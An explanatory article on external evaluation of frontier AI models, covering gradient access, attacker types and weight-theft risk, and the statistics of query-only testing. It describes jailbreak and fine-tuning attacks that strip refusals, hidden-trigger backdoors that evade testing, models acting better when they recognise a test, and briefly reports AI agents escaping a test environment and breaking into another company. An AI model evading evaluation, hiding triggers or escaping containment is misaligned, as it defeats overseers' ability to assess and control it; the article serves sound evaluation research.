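# Evaluating frontier AI models when attackers may hold gradients but evaluators do not

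## What gradients are, and who has access to them

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, often let government institutes, non-profits and specialist firms test a model before release. These external evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or a network intrusion, and for weak safeguards that let users get help the model should refuse. Most of the leading models are closed, which means the company runs them on its own servers, and outsiders, usually including the evaluators, send text in and read text out. Some attackers may have a copy of the model, which would let them run calculations on its internals that they couldn't run by typing prompts. The most useful of these calculations produces a gradient.

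OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 and since superseded, is a fair example of the access evaluators get. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April, according to the system card quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards across many requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Late, short tests were common. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint (saved version of a model) shortly before launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external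 testing* (2026).

If a thief had copied GPT-5.5 that same week, the thief would have had no deadline, no account that could be banned and no filters between prompt and model, and could have computed as many gradients as the hardware allowed. The evaluator would still have had to assess the thief's chances of success reliably from a few days of queries.

### Weights, activations, logits and gradients

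A language model is a long chain of arithmetic. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers, an embedding, for each one. Layer after layer then multiplies and adds. The numbers that do the multiplying are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use; whoever holds them can run, inspect and retrain the model. The intermediate results, which differ with every input, are the activations. At the far end comes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, the logit $z_i$, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

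$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A gradient also requires a score that somebody wants to change. Suppose a toy model has only two possible first words, "Sorry" with a logit of 2 and "Sure" with a logit of 0. The formula gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the model usually refuses. Someone who wants it to comply can choose the loss $L = -\log p_{\text{Sure}}$, which is about 2.13 here and falls as compliance becomes more likely. The slope of $L$ with respect to the "Sure" logit is $p_{\text{Sure}} - 1$, or about −0.88, so raising that logit by 0.1 lowers the loss by roughly 0.09.

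The chain rule of calculus extends the same calculation backwards through every layer, giving a slope for each activation, each weight and each number in the input embeddings. Together these slopes form the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input or the weights most changes the chosen score. A single backward pass computes all the slopes with about as much compute as a few ordinary runs, even for a model with billions of weights. The alternative is to change the numbers one at a time and measure the effect on the score, but someone who can only query the model cannot change its weights at all.

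### Changing the input or changing the weights

A gradient has two quite different uses for an attacker, and for an evaluator who wants to imitate one.

One use of gradients is to search for a better input. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient points to the changes in the prompt that would lower the loss most. This is easy with images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but harder with text, because a token can only be swapped for a different one. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes an early attack of this kind, on models long since superseded. It used the gradient only to shortlist promising replacement tokens, then ran the model to see which of them helped. The result is a piece of text that can be used without gradients, so an attacker can find it on one model and try it on another whose weights are out of reach (a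 transfer attack).

The other use of gradients is to change the weights while the prompts stay fixed. Developers train models this way, and fine-tuning is a short further round of training. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on examples of compliance gets a modified model that refuses less. The original on the company's servers is unchanged, so the attacker has to possess the modified model or rent it through a fine-tuning service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for models that resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

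*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between input-space attacks, which alter only the prompt, and model tampering attacks, which alter the weights or interfere with the activations while the model runs. Attacks of both kinds can use gradients. Of the five input-space attacks in the paper's experiments, two use gradients and three do not. Whether an attack needs gradients is therefore a separate question from whether it changes the model, and a result about prompts does not automatically carry over to fine-tuning.

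### Degrees of access

Black-box access, or query-only access, is the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities or selected activations. White-box access is full use of activations, gradients and fine-tuning, either by holding the weights or through an interface the developer controls. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call the interface version "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any calculation on the model but cannot copy it. They call access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box" access.

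Definitions of white-box and grey-box access vary. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. Its white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, while an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data counts as grey-box. Someone who has stolen only the weights is therefore a grey-box attacker under NIST's definition but has white-box access under that of Casper and colleagues. Casper and colleagues also classify fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and only fine-tuning with a loss function of the evaluator's choosing as white-box. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) instead ranks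 access by depth, from the output to the logits and then back through the hidden layers to the first. That scale does not include gradients. Because definitions vary, a reader who sees "white-box" in an evaluation report should look for the list of signals the evaluator actually had.

An evaluator also needs information about the model and time to work on it. Charnock and colleagues define access levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine both with access to the model. In the table, a helpful-only model is a version without refusal training, a chain of thought is the model's written reasoning, and classifiers are the filters that screen prompts and answers.

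| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to checkpoints and helpful-only versions; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | System prompt; outline of training topics; safeguards and how well they perform; the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control of sampling, classifier responses | AL1, plus settings used when the model runs and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
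| AL3 | AL2, plus full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss; the classifiers themselves | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Only AL3 includes access to gradients. AL1 is black-box, but it lets evaluators switch off the classifiers and query a version of the model that never learned to refuse, which paying customers cannot do. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step-changes or cases where the release decision depends on the result. They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and read AL1 as the minimum the code requires. This matching is their interpretation, and they say the code allows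 others.

AL1 requires twenty business days, or four working weeks. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a week or less. An evaluation that short does not meet AL1, however good its queries were.

### Who holds the gradients

A model's developer always has access to its gradients, because training consists of repeatedly computing gradients and using them to adjust the weights. The gap in access is between the strongest attackers, who may have gradients, and outside evaluators, who do not.

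Anyone with suitable hardware, including an evaluator, can compute the gradients of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. With a closed model, an attacker can get exact gradients if the weights are stolen or leaked, or can use gradients from a closely related model or a model trained to imitate it. Evaluators need the developer's permission, which has rarely been given. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model. Outsiders can even end up with less than black-box access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was a six-day visit by three researchers to OpenAI's offices. The researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

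Evaluators' access changed in the autumn, when Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the terms fall short of employee-level access. Employee-like access does not necessarily include gradients. Where it does, the evaluator can compute gradients on a model that nearly every attacker can only query.

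### A test finds a lower bound

Write $B(x)$ for how harmful the model's behaviour is on input $x$, $X$ for the set of all possible inputs, and $S$ for the inputs that the evaluator tried. Then

$$\max_{x \in S} B(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} B(x)$$

The worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. Che and colleagues treat this as a fundamental limitation of evaluating a model through its inputs, because nobody can try every input. They point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ such strings, and an evaluator who sent a million prompts a second for a week would try fewer than $10^{12}$.

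So a successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. AISI's jailbreak proved that GPT-5.5's safeguards could be bypassed. OpenAI later said that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but this covered only the jailbreaks that somebody had already found.

For an attacker with the weights there is a second gap on top of the first. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $R$ the set of weights the attacker could reach by fine-tuning, including $\theta$ itself. Then

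$$\max_{x \in X} B(x;\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\theta' \in R}\,\max_{x \in X} B(x;\theta')$$

and a test that only varies prompts sits two inequalities below the thief's worst case.

Gradients help an evaluator raise the observed maximum, because a guided search wastes fewer attempts. That maximum is still not an upper bound, because a search that follows the gradient stops at a good result without proving that no better one exists. This limitation applies at AL3 as much as at AL1.

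### The argument of 2024

The debate over evaluators' access largely began with Casper and colleagues. When they wrote, all publicly known voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had been black-box, and they worried that this practice would be written into regulation.

Their case starts from the same limit, that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions (for instance, that attackers will write the sort of prompts the testers wrote). Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and their results depend on those guesses. They also cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

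With access to a model's internals, an auditor can search with gradients, fine-tune to bring out dormant abilities, and sometimes gather evidence that a fault is absent. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect cases in which it treats conservative and liberal users alike. An auditor who can also see its activations can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them. This is better evidence, but it depends on the classifier being good enough to detect such a representation.

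Casper and colleagues apply all this even to systems that the public will only query. They observe that many black-box attacks are indirect white-box attacks, in which the attacker finds a prompt on an open model and tries it on the closed one, or roughly estimates the gradient from many queries. They respond to the objection that deeper access invites leaks by proposing controlled interfaces, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and contracts like those that bind financial auditors. They concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

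The logical part of this argument is hard to fault. The best evidence at the time for the practical part, that gradients help testers find more flaws, came from image models, where gradient-based attacks dominate. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that gradients are harder to use with text, and that people writing prompts had produced some of the most effective attacks on language models. They concluded that white-box and outside-the-box access are "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit.

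Other researchers think auditors need less access, or that the access they need depends on the audit's purpose. Goyal and colleagues object that the dispute neglects how much data and computing power the auditor has. Stephen Casper, lead author of the 2024 paper, also co-wrote the papers by Che and by Charnock, so the three should not count as independent support for deeper access.

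## Choosing which attackers the evaluation must cover

The first step is to list the attackers before choosing tests, because a model can be safe against one attacker and vulnerable to another. Filters that stop every known jailbreak on a company's servers do nothing against someone who runs a stolen copy on rented hardware. A model may also be hard to misuse through a chat window even if an hour of fine-tuning would remove its refusals.

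### Five kinds of attacker

Ordinary users of a hosted model send prompts and read answers. They can't compute anything inside the model, but they can try transfer attacks found by others. They face all of the developer's protections, both the weight-level safeguards trained into the model, such as refusals, and the system-level safeguards around it. For its more capable models, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and rapid response. The developer can also react when an attack gets through. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations that used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic disrupted each one and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

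Some customers get a little more than answers. Suppose a change of wording raises the probability of "Sure" in the previous section's toy model from 0.12 to 0.15. A customer whose interface returns token probabilities sees the increase after one query, while a customer who sees only answers would need roughly 2,000 of them for each wording to detect it reliably. For customers of a fine-tuning service, the developer's servers compute gradients on the customer's examples and produce a modified model, which the customer can use but not download. The developer can keep its filters around that model even if fine-tuning removes the refusals.

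Other attackers hold the weights of a model related to the target, such as an open-weight model from the same developer or a copy made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They can compute exact gradients for the related model, but those gradients are only a guide to the target. An evaluation of the target should cover transfer attacks, which are developed on the related model and then used against the target with all its safeguards in place. Attackers can also use the copy itself instead of attacking the target. The evaluator should list this risk separately, because no change to the target's filters will fix it.

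Insiders are people whose work gives them access to the model, including the developer's employees, contractors and cloud company staff. What they can compute depends on their job. Some may only be able to query an internal version with the filters off, while researchers who train the model compute gradients every day. Access controls, logs and two-person approval rules hinder them, and the developer can revoke their access as long as the weights haven't left its systems. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

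A thief with the full weights can compute everything the developer can. The research organisation RAND (2024) concluded that, besides the weights, such a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) to misuse it. RAND estimated that the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

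| Attacker | What they can compute | Safeguards that still stand | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of a hosted model | Nothing inside the model | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, account bans | Ban the account, improve the filters, retrain the model |
| User of token probabilities or a fine-tuning service | Small changes in the chance of an answer; a modified model, without its gradients | Classifiers, monitoring and bans; refusal training may not survive fine-tuning | The same, and delete the modified model or withdraw the feature |
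| Holder of a related open-weight model or a distilled copy | Exact gradients for the relative, which approximate the target's | For prompts sent to the target, all of them; for use of the copy, only what the copy itself has | Block the prompts; cannot recall the copy |
| Insider | Anything from unfiltered queries to full gradients, depending on the job | Access controls, logs, joint approval; often no classifiers | Revoke access and investigate, if the weights have not left |
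| Thief with full weights | Everything, including exact gradients and any fine-tuning | Weight-level safeguards, until the thief removes them | Almost nothing: cannot patch, monitor or recall the copy |

One person can be several of these attackers in turn, since an insider who copies the weights becomes a thief. The evaluator also needs to specify how much money, skill and time each attacker on the list has. "A user of the hosted model" could mean a bored teenager or a well-funded team working full-time for six months, and a test that simulates the teenager gives little evidence of what the team could do.

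### Judging the likelihood of theft

Every evaluation of a hosted model should cover ordinary users. Whether it should also cover attackers who steal the weights depends largely on how likely theft is, and RAND has published the most systematic public study of that question. After interviewing about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribes, wiretaps and armed break-ins. The list also includes distillation and model extraction, so it covers imitating a model as well as copying its weights.

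The experts scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for everyone below the level of leading state-backed groups, and within reach for those groups. An evaluator shouldn't read these scores as the chance that a particular laboratory will lose its weights. They describe a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and an attacker may try more than once. If each of $n$ independent operations succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

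$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 2% chance per operation, thirty operations would succeed at least once about 45% of the time. (These are made-up numbers; nobody outside the intelligence agencies has good ones.)

RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
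| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
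| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

The scheme covers insiders only from SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An evaluator can therefore use a level only as a rough guide to expected security, not as a measurement.

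The limit on how fast data can leave is there because frontier models are large. If the weights take up $S$ bytes, the thief can compress them by a factor $c$, and $r$ bytes per second can leave without anyone noticing, the theft takes

$$t = \frac{S}{c\,r}$$

Stealing a terabyte of model weights at one megabyte per second takes about twelve days, which gives defenders some time. Tenfold compression would cut that to about 28 hours. RAND counted on size to make theft easier to detect or prevent, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the compressibility of weights raises the risk of theft over a network. An evaluator told that a model is too big to steal should ask whether the calculation allowed for compression.

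In December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security at OpenAI and Anthropic was at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

Anthropic's own account of its security is not much more reassuring. According to Faisal, the company's August 2026 risk report put two kinds of attacker "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together new zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about). The company added that no frontier developer meets that bar. Anthropic therefore can't claim to meet RAND's SL4, and the exclusion of sophisticated insiders leaves even SL3 in some doubt.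 The difference between being at SL3 and just below it matters a good deal to an evaluator, because a company fully at SL3 can probably stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee, and one just below it may not.

The developer has said that it doesn't expect to stop a capable state from stealing its model, and it can't undo a theft afterwards. If such a state would badly want the model, that is reason enough for the evaluation to cover an attacker who has stolen it, even without a precise probability of theft. Theft changes less when the model adds little to what anyone can already download, and the evaluator can reasonably spend the time elsewhere.

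### What has happened so far

By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The closest cases are older. RAND counts one known leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and by March the weights were spreading online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. An evaluator should therefore consider both how well the developer guards its own copy and who else has one.

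The Mythos incident of April 2026, sometimes called a leak, was reported as unauthorised use. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 40 companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier breach at another company. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's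 restricted Mythos AI model*.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group had the weights. They could send prompts to a model on someone else's servers, which puts them in the first row of the table with ordinary users, even though their access was unauthorized. The incident still matters for choosing attackers, because an evaluator who assumed that only vetted partners would query Mythos would have been wrong within a day.

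In September 2026, the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI during security testing and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Access to code does not imply access to model weights, and the break-in shows only that one outer layer of security failed.

The evidence for distillation is much stronger. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare reports. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account need not look unusual. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun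 and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly used cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked.

The agencies' advisory describes querying models. It contains no accusation that anyone took weights, and a distilled model has its own weights. But DeepSeek has published the weights of R1 and V3, two of the models named in the advisory. If the agencies are right, anyone can now download a model trained partly on the outputs of closed American models and compute its gradients.

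Some details of the accusation call for caution. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for those two models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list as sources include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in September 2025. They also say only that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them, and reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations. These points don't cast doubt on large-scale distillation itself, which the American companies had reported separately, but they do weaken the case for treating any particular model as a copy of another.

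How much comfort should an evaluator take from the lack of a confirmed theft? I would say little where states are concerned.

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and RAND notes that such intrusions usually go undiscovered for years. A spy who steals a model also has good reason to keep the theft secret. A lack of publicly reported thefts is therefore better evidence about people who would publish or sell the weights than about spies, because others would probably notice a publication or sale.

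### Two ways to choose badly

The most common mistake is to test only the attacker that the evaluator can imitate. An evaluator with query access can imitate an ordinary user well, as AISI did with GPT-5.5. If AISI had found no jailbreak in its six hours, the result would have been some evidence about skilled users with a similar amount of time, but none about someone who had stolen the model's weights. Evaluators introduce the error when they write that "the model's safeguards are robust" without naming the attacker.

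The remedy costs little. The evaluator keeps the other attackers on the list, marks them as untested, and asks the developer questions that don't require gradients:

- Who can read or copy the weights, including at partners and cloud companies?
- Which security level does the developer claim, and has anyone outside the company checked it?
- Has the developer released an open-weight model that shares training data or methods with this one?
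- Does any customer get token probabilities or fine-tuning?

The answers won't show how an attack would turn out, but they show which untested attackers matter most.

The opposite mistake is to test every model as if it had been stolen. A model that passes such a test is safe with any attacker, but capable models rarely pass, because fine-tuning can remove their refusals in minutes. A test that nearly every model fails can't help anyone choose between them. Suppose two companies host the same model, and users have found a prompt that defeats its refusals. One company has no filters, and the other has filters that stop 99 of every 100 harmful requests. If each company receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, the first answers all 1,000 and the second answers 10. An evaluator who tests only [the weights, as a thief would](#) finds no difference between the two companies.

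The two mistakes also lead developers to fix the wrong thing. Better filters don't prevent theft, which requires better security and fewer people with access to the weights, and those measures don't stop a jailbreak that works for any paying customer. For a leading model with dangerous capabilities, the evaluator needs to report a separate result for each attacker, or state plainly that there isn't one.

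## What queries alone can and cannot show

By sending prompts and reading answers, an evaluator can measure how often a model fails on the kind of prompt sent. Readers can be misled if they treat that failure rate as an attacker's chance of success. How much the rate can tell them about that chance is partly a matter of arithmetic, which is simplest when the evaluator picks prompts at random and the model passes every one.

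### Clean runs and the rule of three

Suppose the model fails on a random prompt with probability $\varepsilon$, and each prompt is an independent draw. The chance that $m$ queries all come back clean is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the first failure turns up after 1,000 queries on average, yet 1,000 queries in a row come back clean about 37% of the time. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ to be no more than 0.05. For small $\varepsilon$, $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is very close to $-\varepsilon$, so the condition becomes

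$$m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this gives 2,996 queries, the figure in Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026). Without the approximation, the result is 2,995, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

Solving the formula for the failure rate gives the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After $m$ queries without a failure, the evaluator can rule out failure rates above about $3/m$ with 95% confidence. This means that a model with a higher failure rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, not that the model has a 95% chance of being safe.

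The table gives exact counts. The first three also appear in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems. The last column shows how easily a model with that failure rate passes AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

| Clean random queries | Failure rate ruled out (95% confidence) | Expected successes in a million attempts at that rate | Chance of a clean run on 520 prompts at that rate |
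|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 100,000 | Practically zero |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 59.4% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 | 94.9% |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 10 | 99.5% |

Even a modest run of queries without a failure is useful evidence about failures that happen about once in a hundred queries. Kaur compares a model that fails 1% of the time with one that fails 0.5% of the time. The safer model is about 14 times as likely to complete 520 queries without a failure. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a clean run barely helps the evaluator tell which model they are testing.

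One harmful answer in 520 would be evidence for the safer model in the first comparison, because the worse model should produce about five. So although a single success proves that the safeguards can be beaten, it may provide less evidence of how often they fail than a run with no harmful answers.

All of this assumes independent prompts, and real test sets seldom consist of them. Their writers usually produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt from a template will probably handle the others. With $k$ prompts per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by

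$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. A run with no failures then rules out failure rates above roughly 2%, instead of above 0.57%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

Evaluators also need to say what they counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but as Kaur points out, the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response (1.2%) but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

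If the person or program grading the answers notices only half of the harmful ones, the evaluator needs twice as many clean queries to rule out the same failure rate.

### An attacker with many attempts

A low failure rate can still give an attacker who tries many times a good chance of success. At a failure rate of $\varepsilon$, an attacker who makes $N$ independent attempts expects $\varepsilon N$ successes, and the chance of at least one grows with $N$. After 2,995 clean queries, the evaluator can't rule out a failure rate just under 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

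To show that $N$ attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing any success, an evaluator must show that the per-attempt success rate $\varepsilon$ is below about $0.05/N$. By the rule of three, that takes about $58N$ queries without a success, or about 58,000 for an attacker with 1,000 attempts.

Even that holds only if the attacker draws prompts from the same distribution as the evaluator. Attackers instead reword refused prompts and try again, or copy a jailbreak from someone else. Suppose one prompt in a billion contains a phrase that defeats the safeguards. Random sampling would need about three billion queries for a 95% chance of hitting it. An attacker who has found the phrase can include it in every later prompt and succeed nearly 100% of the time. The evaluator's bound would still be correct for random prompts, but it would not apply to this attacker's prompts.

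Kaur shows formally that clean results on one distribution of inputs put no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the evaluator adds an assumption that links the two. All the harm could come from inputs that the test almost never includes but real users send constantly.

Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is expected because most real queries are harmless. The test prompts should instead be compared with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

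### Counting campaigns instead of prompts

The evaluator can search too, and good red teams do. When an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one after reading the last answer, the prompts are not independent trials, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An independent repeat means starting again with a different operator and no shared notes.

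When each campaign counts as one trial, the number of trials is very small. If AISI's six hours of work on GPT-5.5 had ended without a jailbreak, the exact form of the rule, $1-0.05^{1/n}$ with $n = 1$, would have excluded only success rates above 95% for similar campaigns. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 failed campaigns, each by a fresh team, and nobody has the budget for that.

Kaur's alternative is to ask how well the campaign separates weak models from strong ones. Let $q_1$ be the chance that it succeeds against a model with unacceptable weaknesses, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After $n$ independent failed campaigns, the odds that the model is unacceptable change by a factor of

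$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine, so an evaluator who started at even odds would end at a 10% chance that the model is unacceptable. Random prompts with a failure rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure divides the odds by only 1.5. (Kaur chose these numbers to illustrate the formula and did not measure them.)

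Even when an attack has a high success rate elsewhere, its failure is informative only if the evaluator also tries the same campaign on a reference model with a known weakness and reports how often it works. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. The rate will also overstate how sensitive the campaign is on the target if the target behaves better when it recognises a test.

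### Srivastava's bounds

Srivastava tries to prove how badly a query-only evaluator can misjudge a model that behaves differently in tests and in deployment. The model has a hidden trigger, some property of the input that switches it from safe to unsafe behaviour. Test inputs contain the trigger with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and deployment inputs contain it with probability at least $\delta$, where $\delta > \varepsilon$. Each answer has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the worst possible), and $L$ is the difference in average loss between triggered and ordinary inputs. The evaluator has to estimate the average loss in deployment.

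Srivastava mentions a language model tested on hardly any toxic prompts and then released to users who write them all the time, and a self-driving car rarely tested in snow. The trigger can thus arise from training by accident, without anyone trying to hide it.

For a passive evaluator, who draws $m$ random test inputs, Srivastava proves that no method of estimation can guarantee an average error below

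$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers on every input without the trigger. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the test contains no trigger, so both models give the same answers. The evaluator then has to give the same estimate for both, although their true risks differ by at least $\delta L$. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least half that difference for one of the models. If the two models are equally likely, the evaluator makes an error this large at least half of the time, and multiplying the two halves gives the factor of a quarter.

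Take $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $m = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $L = 1$. The chance of meeting no trigger is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 0.905, and the bound is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{4}\times 0.905 \approx 0.113$$

An average error of at least 0.11 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. With 30,000 queries, this lower bound falls to about 0.006 because the test would probably include a trigger.

This fault affects half of all real queries, so it would probably become apparent soon after launch. For a hosted model, the example therefore supports monitoring as much as deeper access before release.

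The adaptive evaluator chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava's bound for this case is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

The construction selects the triggers with a random function, so every new input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of containing one. After $m$ queries, the evaluator has found a trigger with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. Adaptive searching does not help because earlier answers give no information about where the triggers are.

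Srivastava's third result uses a trapdoor one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, the trapdoor. Every input has two parts, $x$ and $\pi$, and the model misbehaves when $f(\pi) = x$. An attacker with the trapdoor can find a matching $\pi$ for any $x$, so every attack succeeds and $\delta = 1$. Without the trapdoor, the evaluator can find a match only by luck, and no feasible number of queries will reliably distinguish the unsafe model from a safe one.

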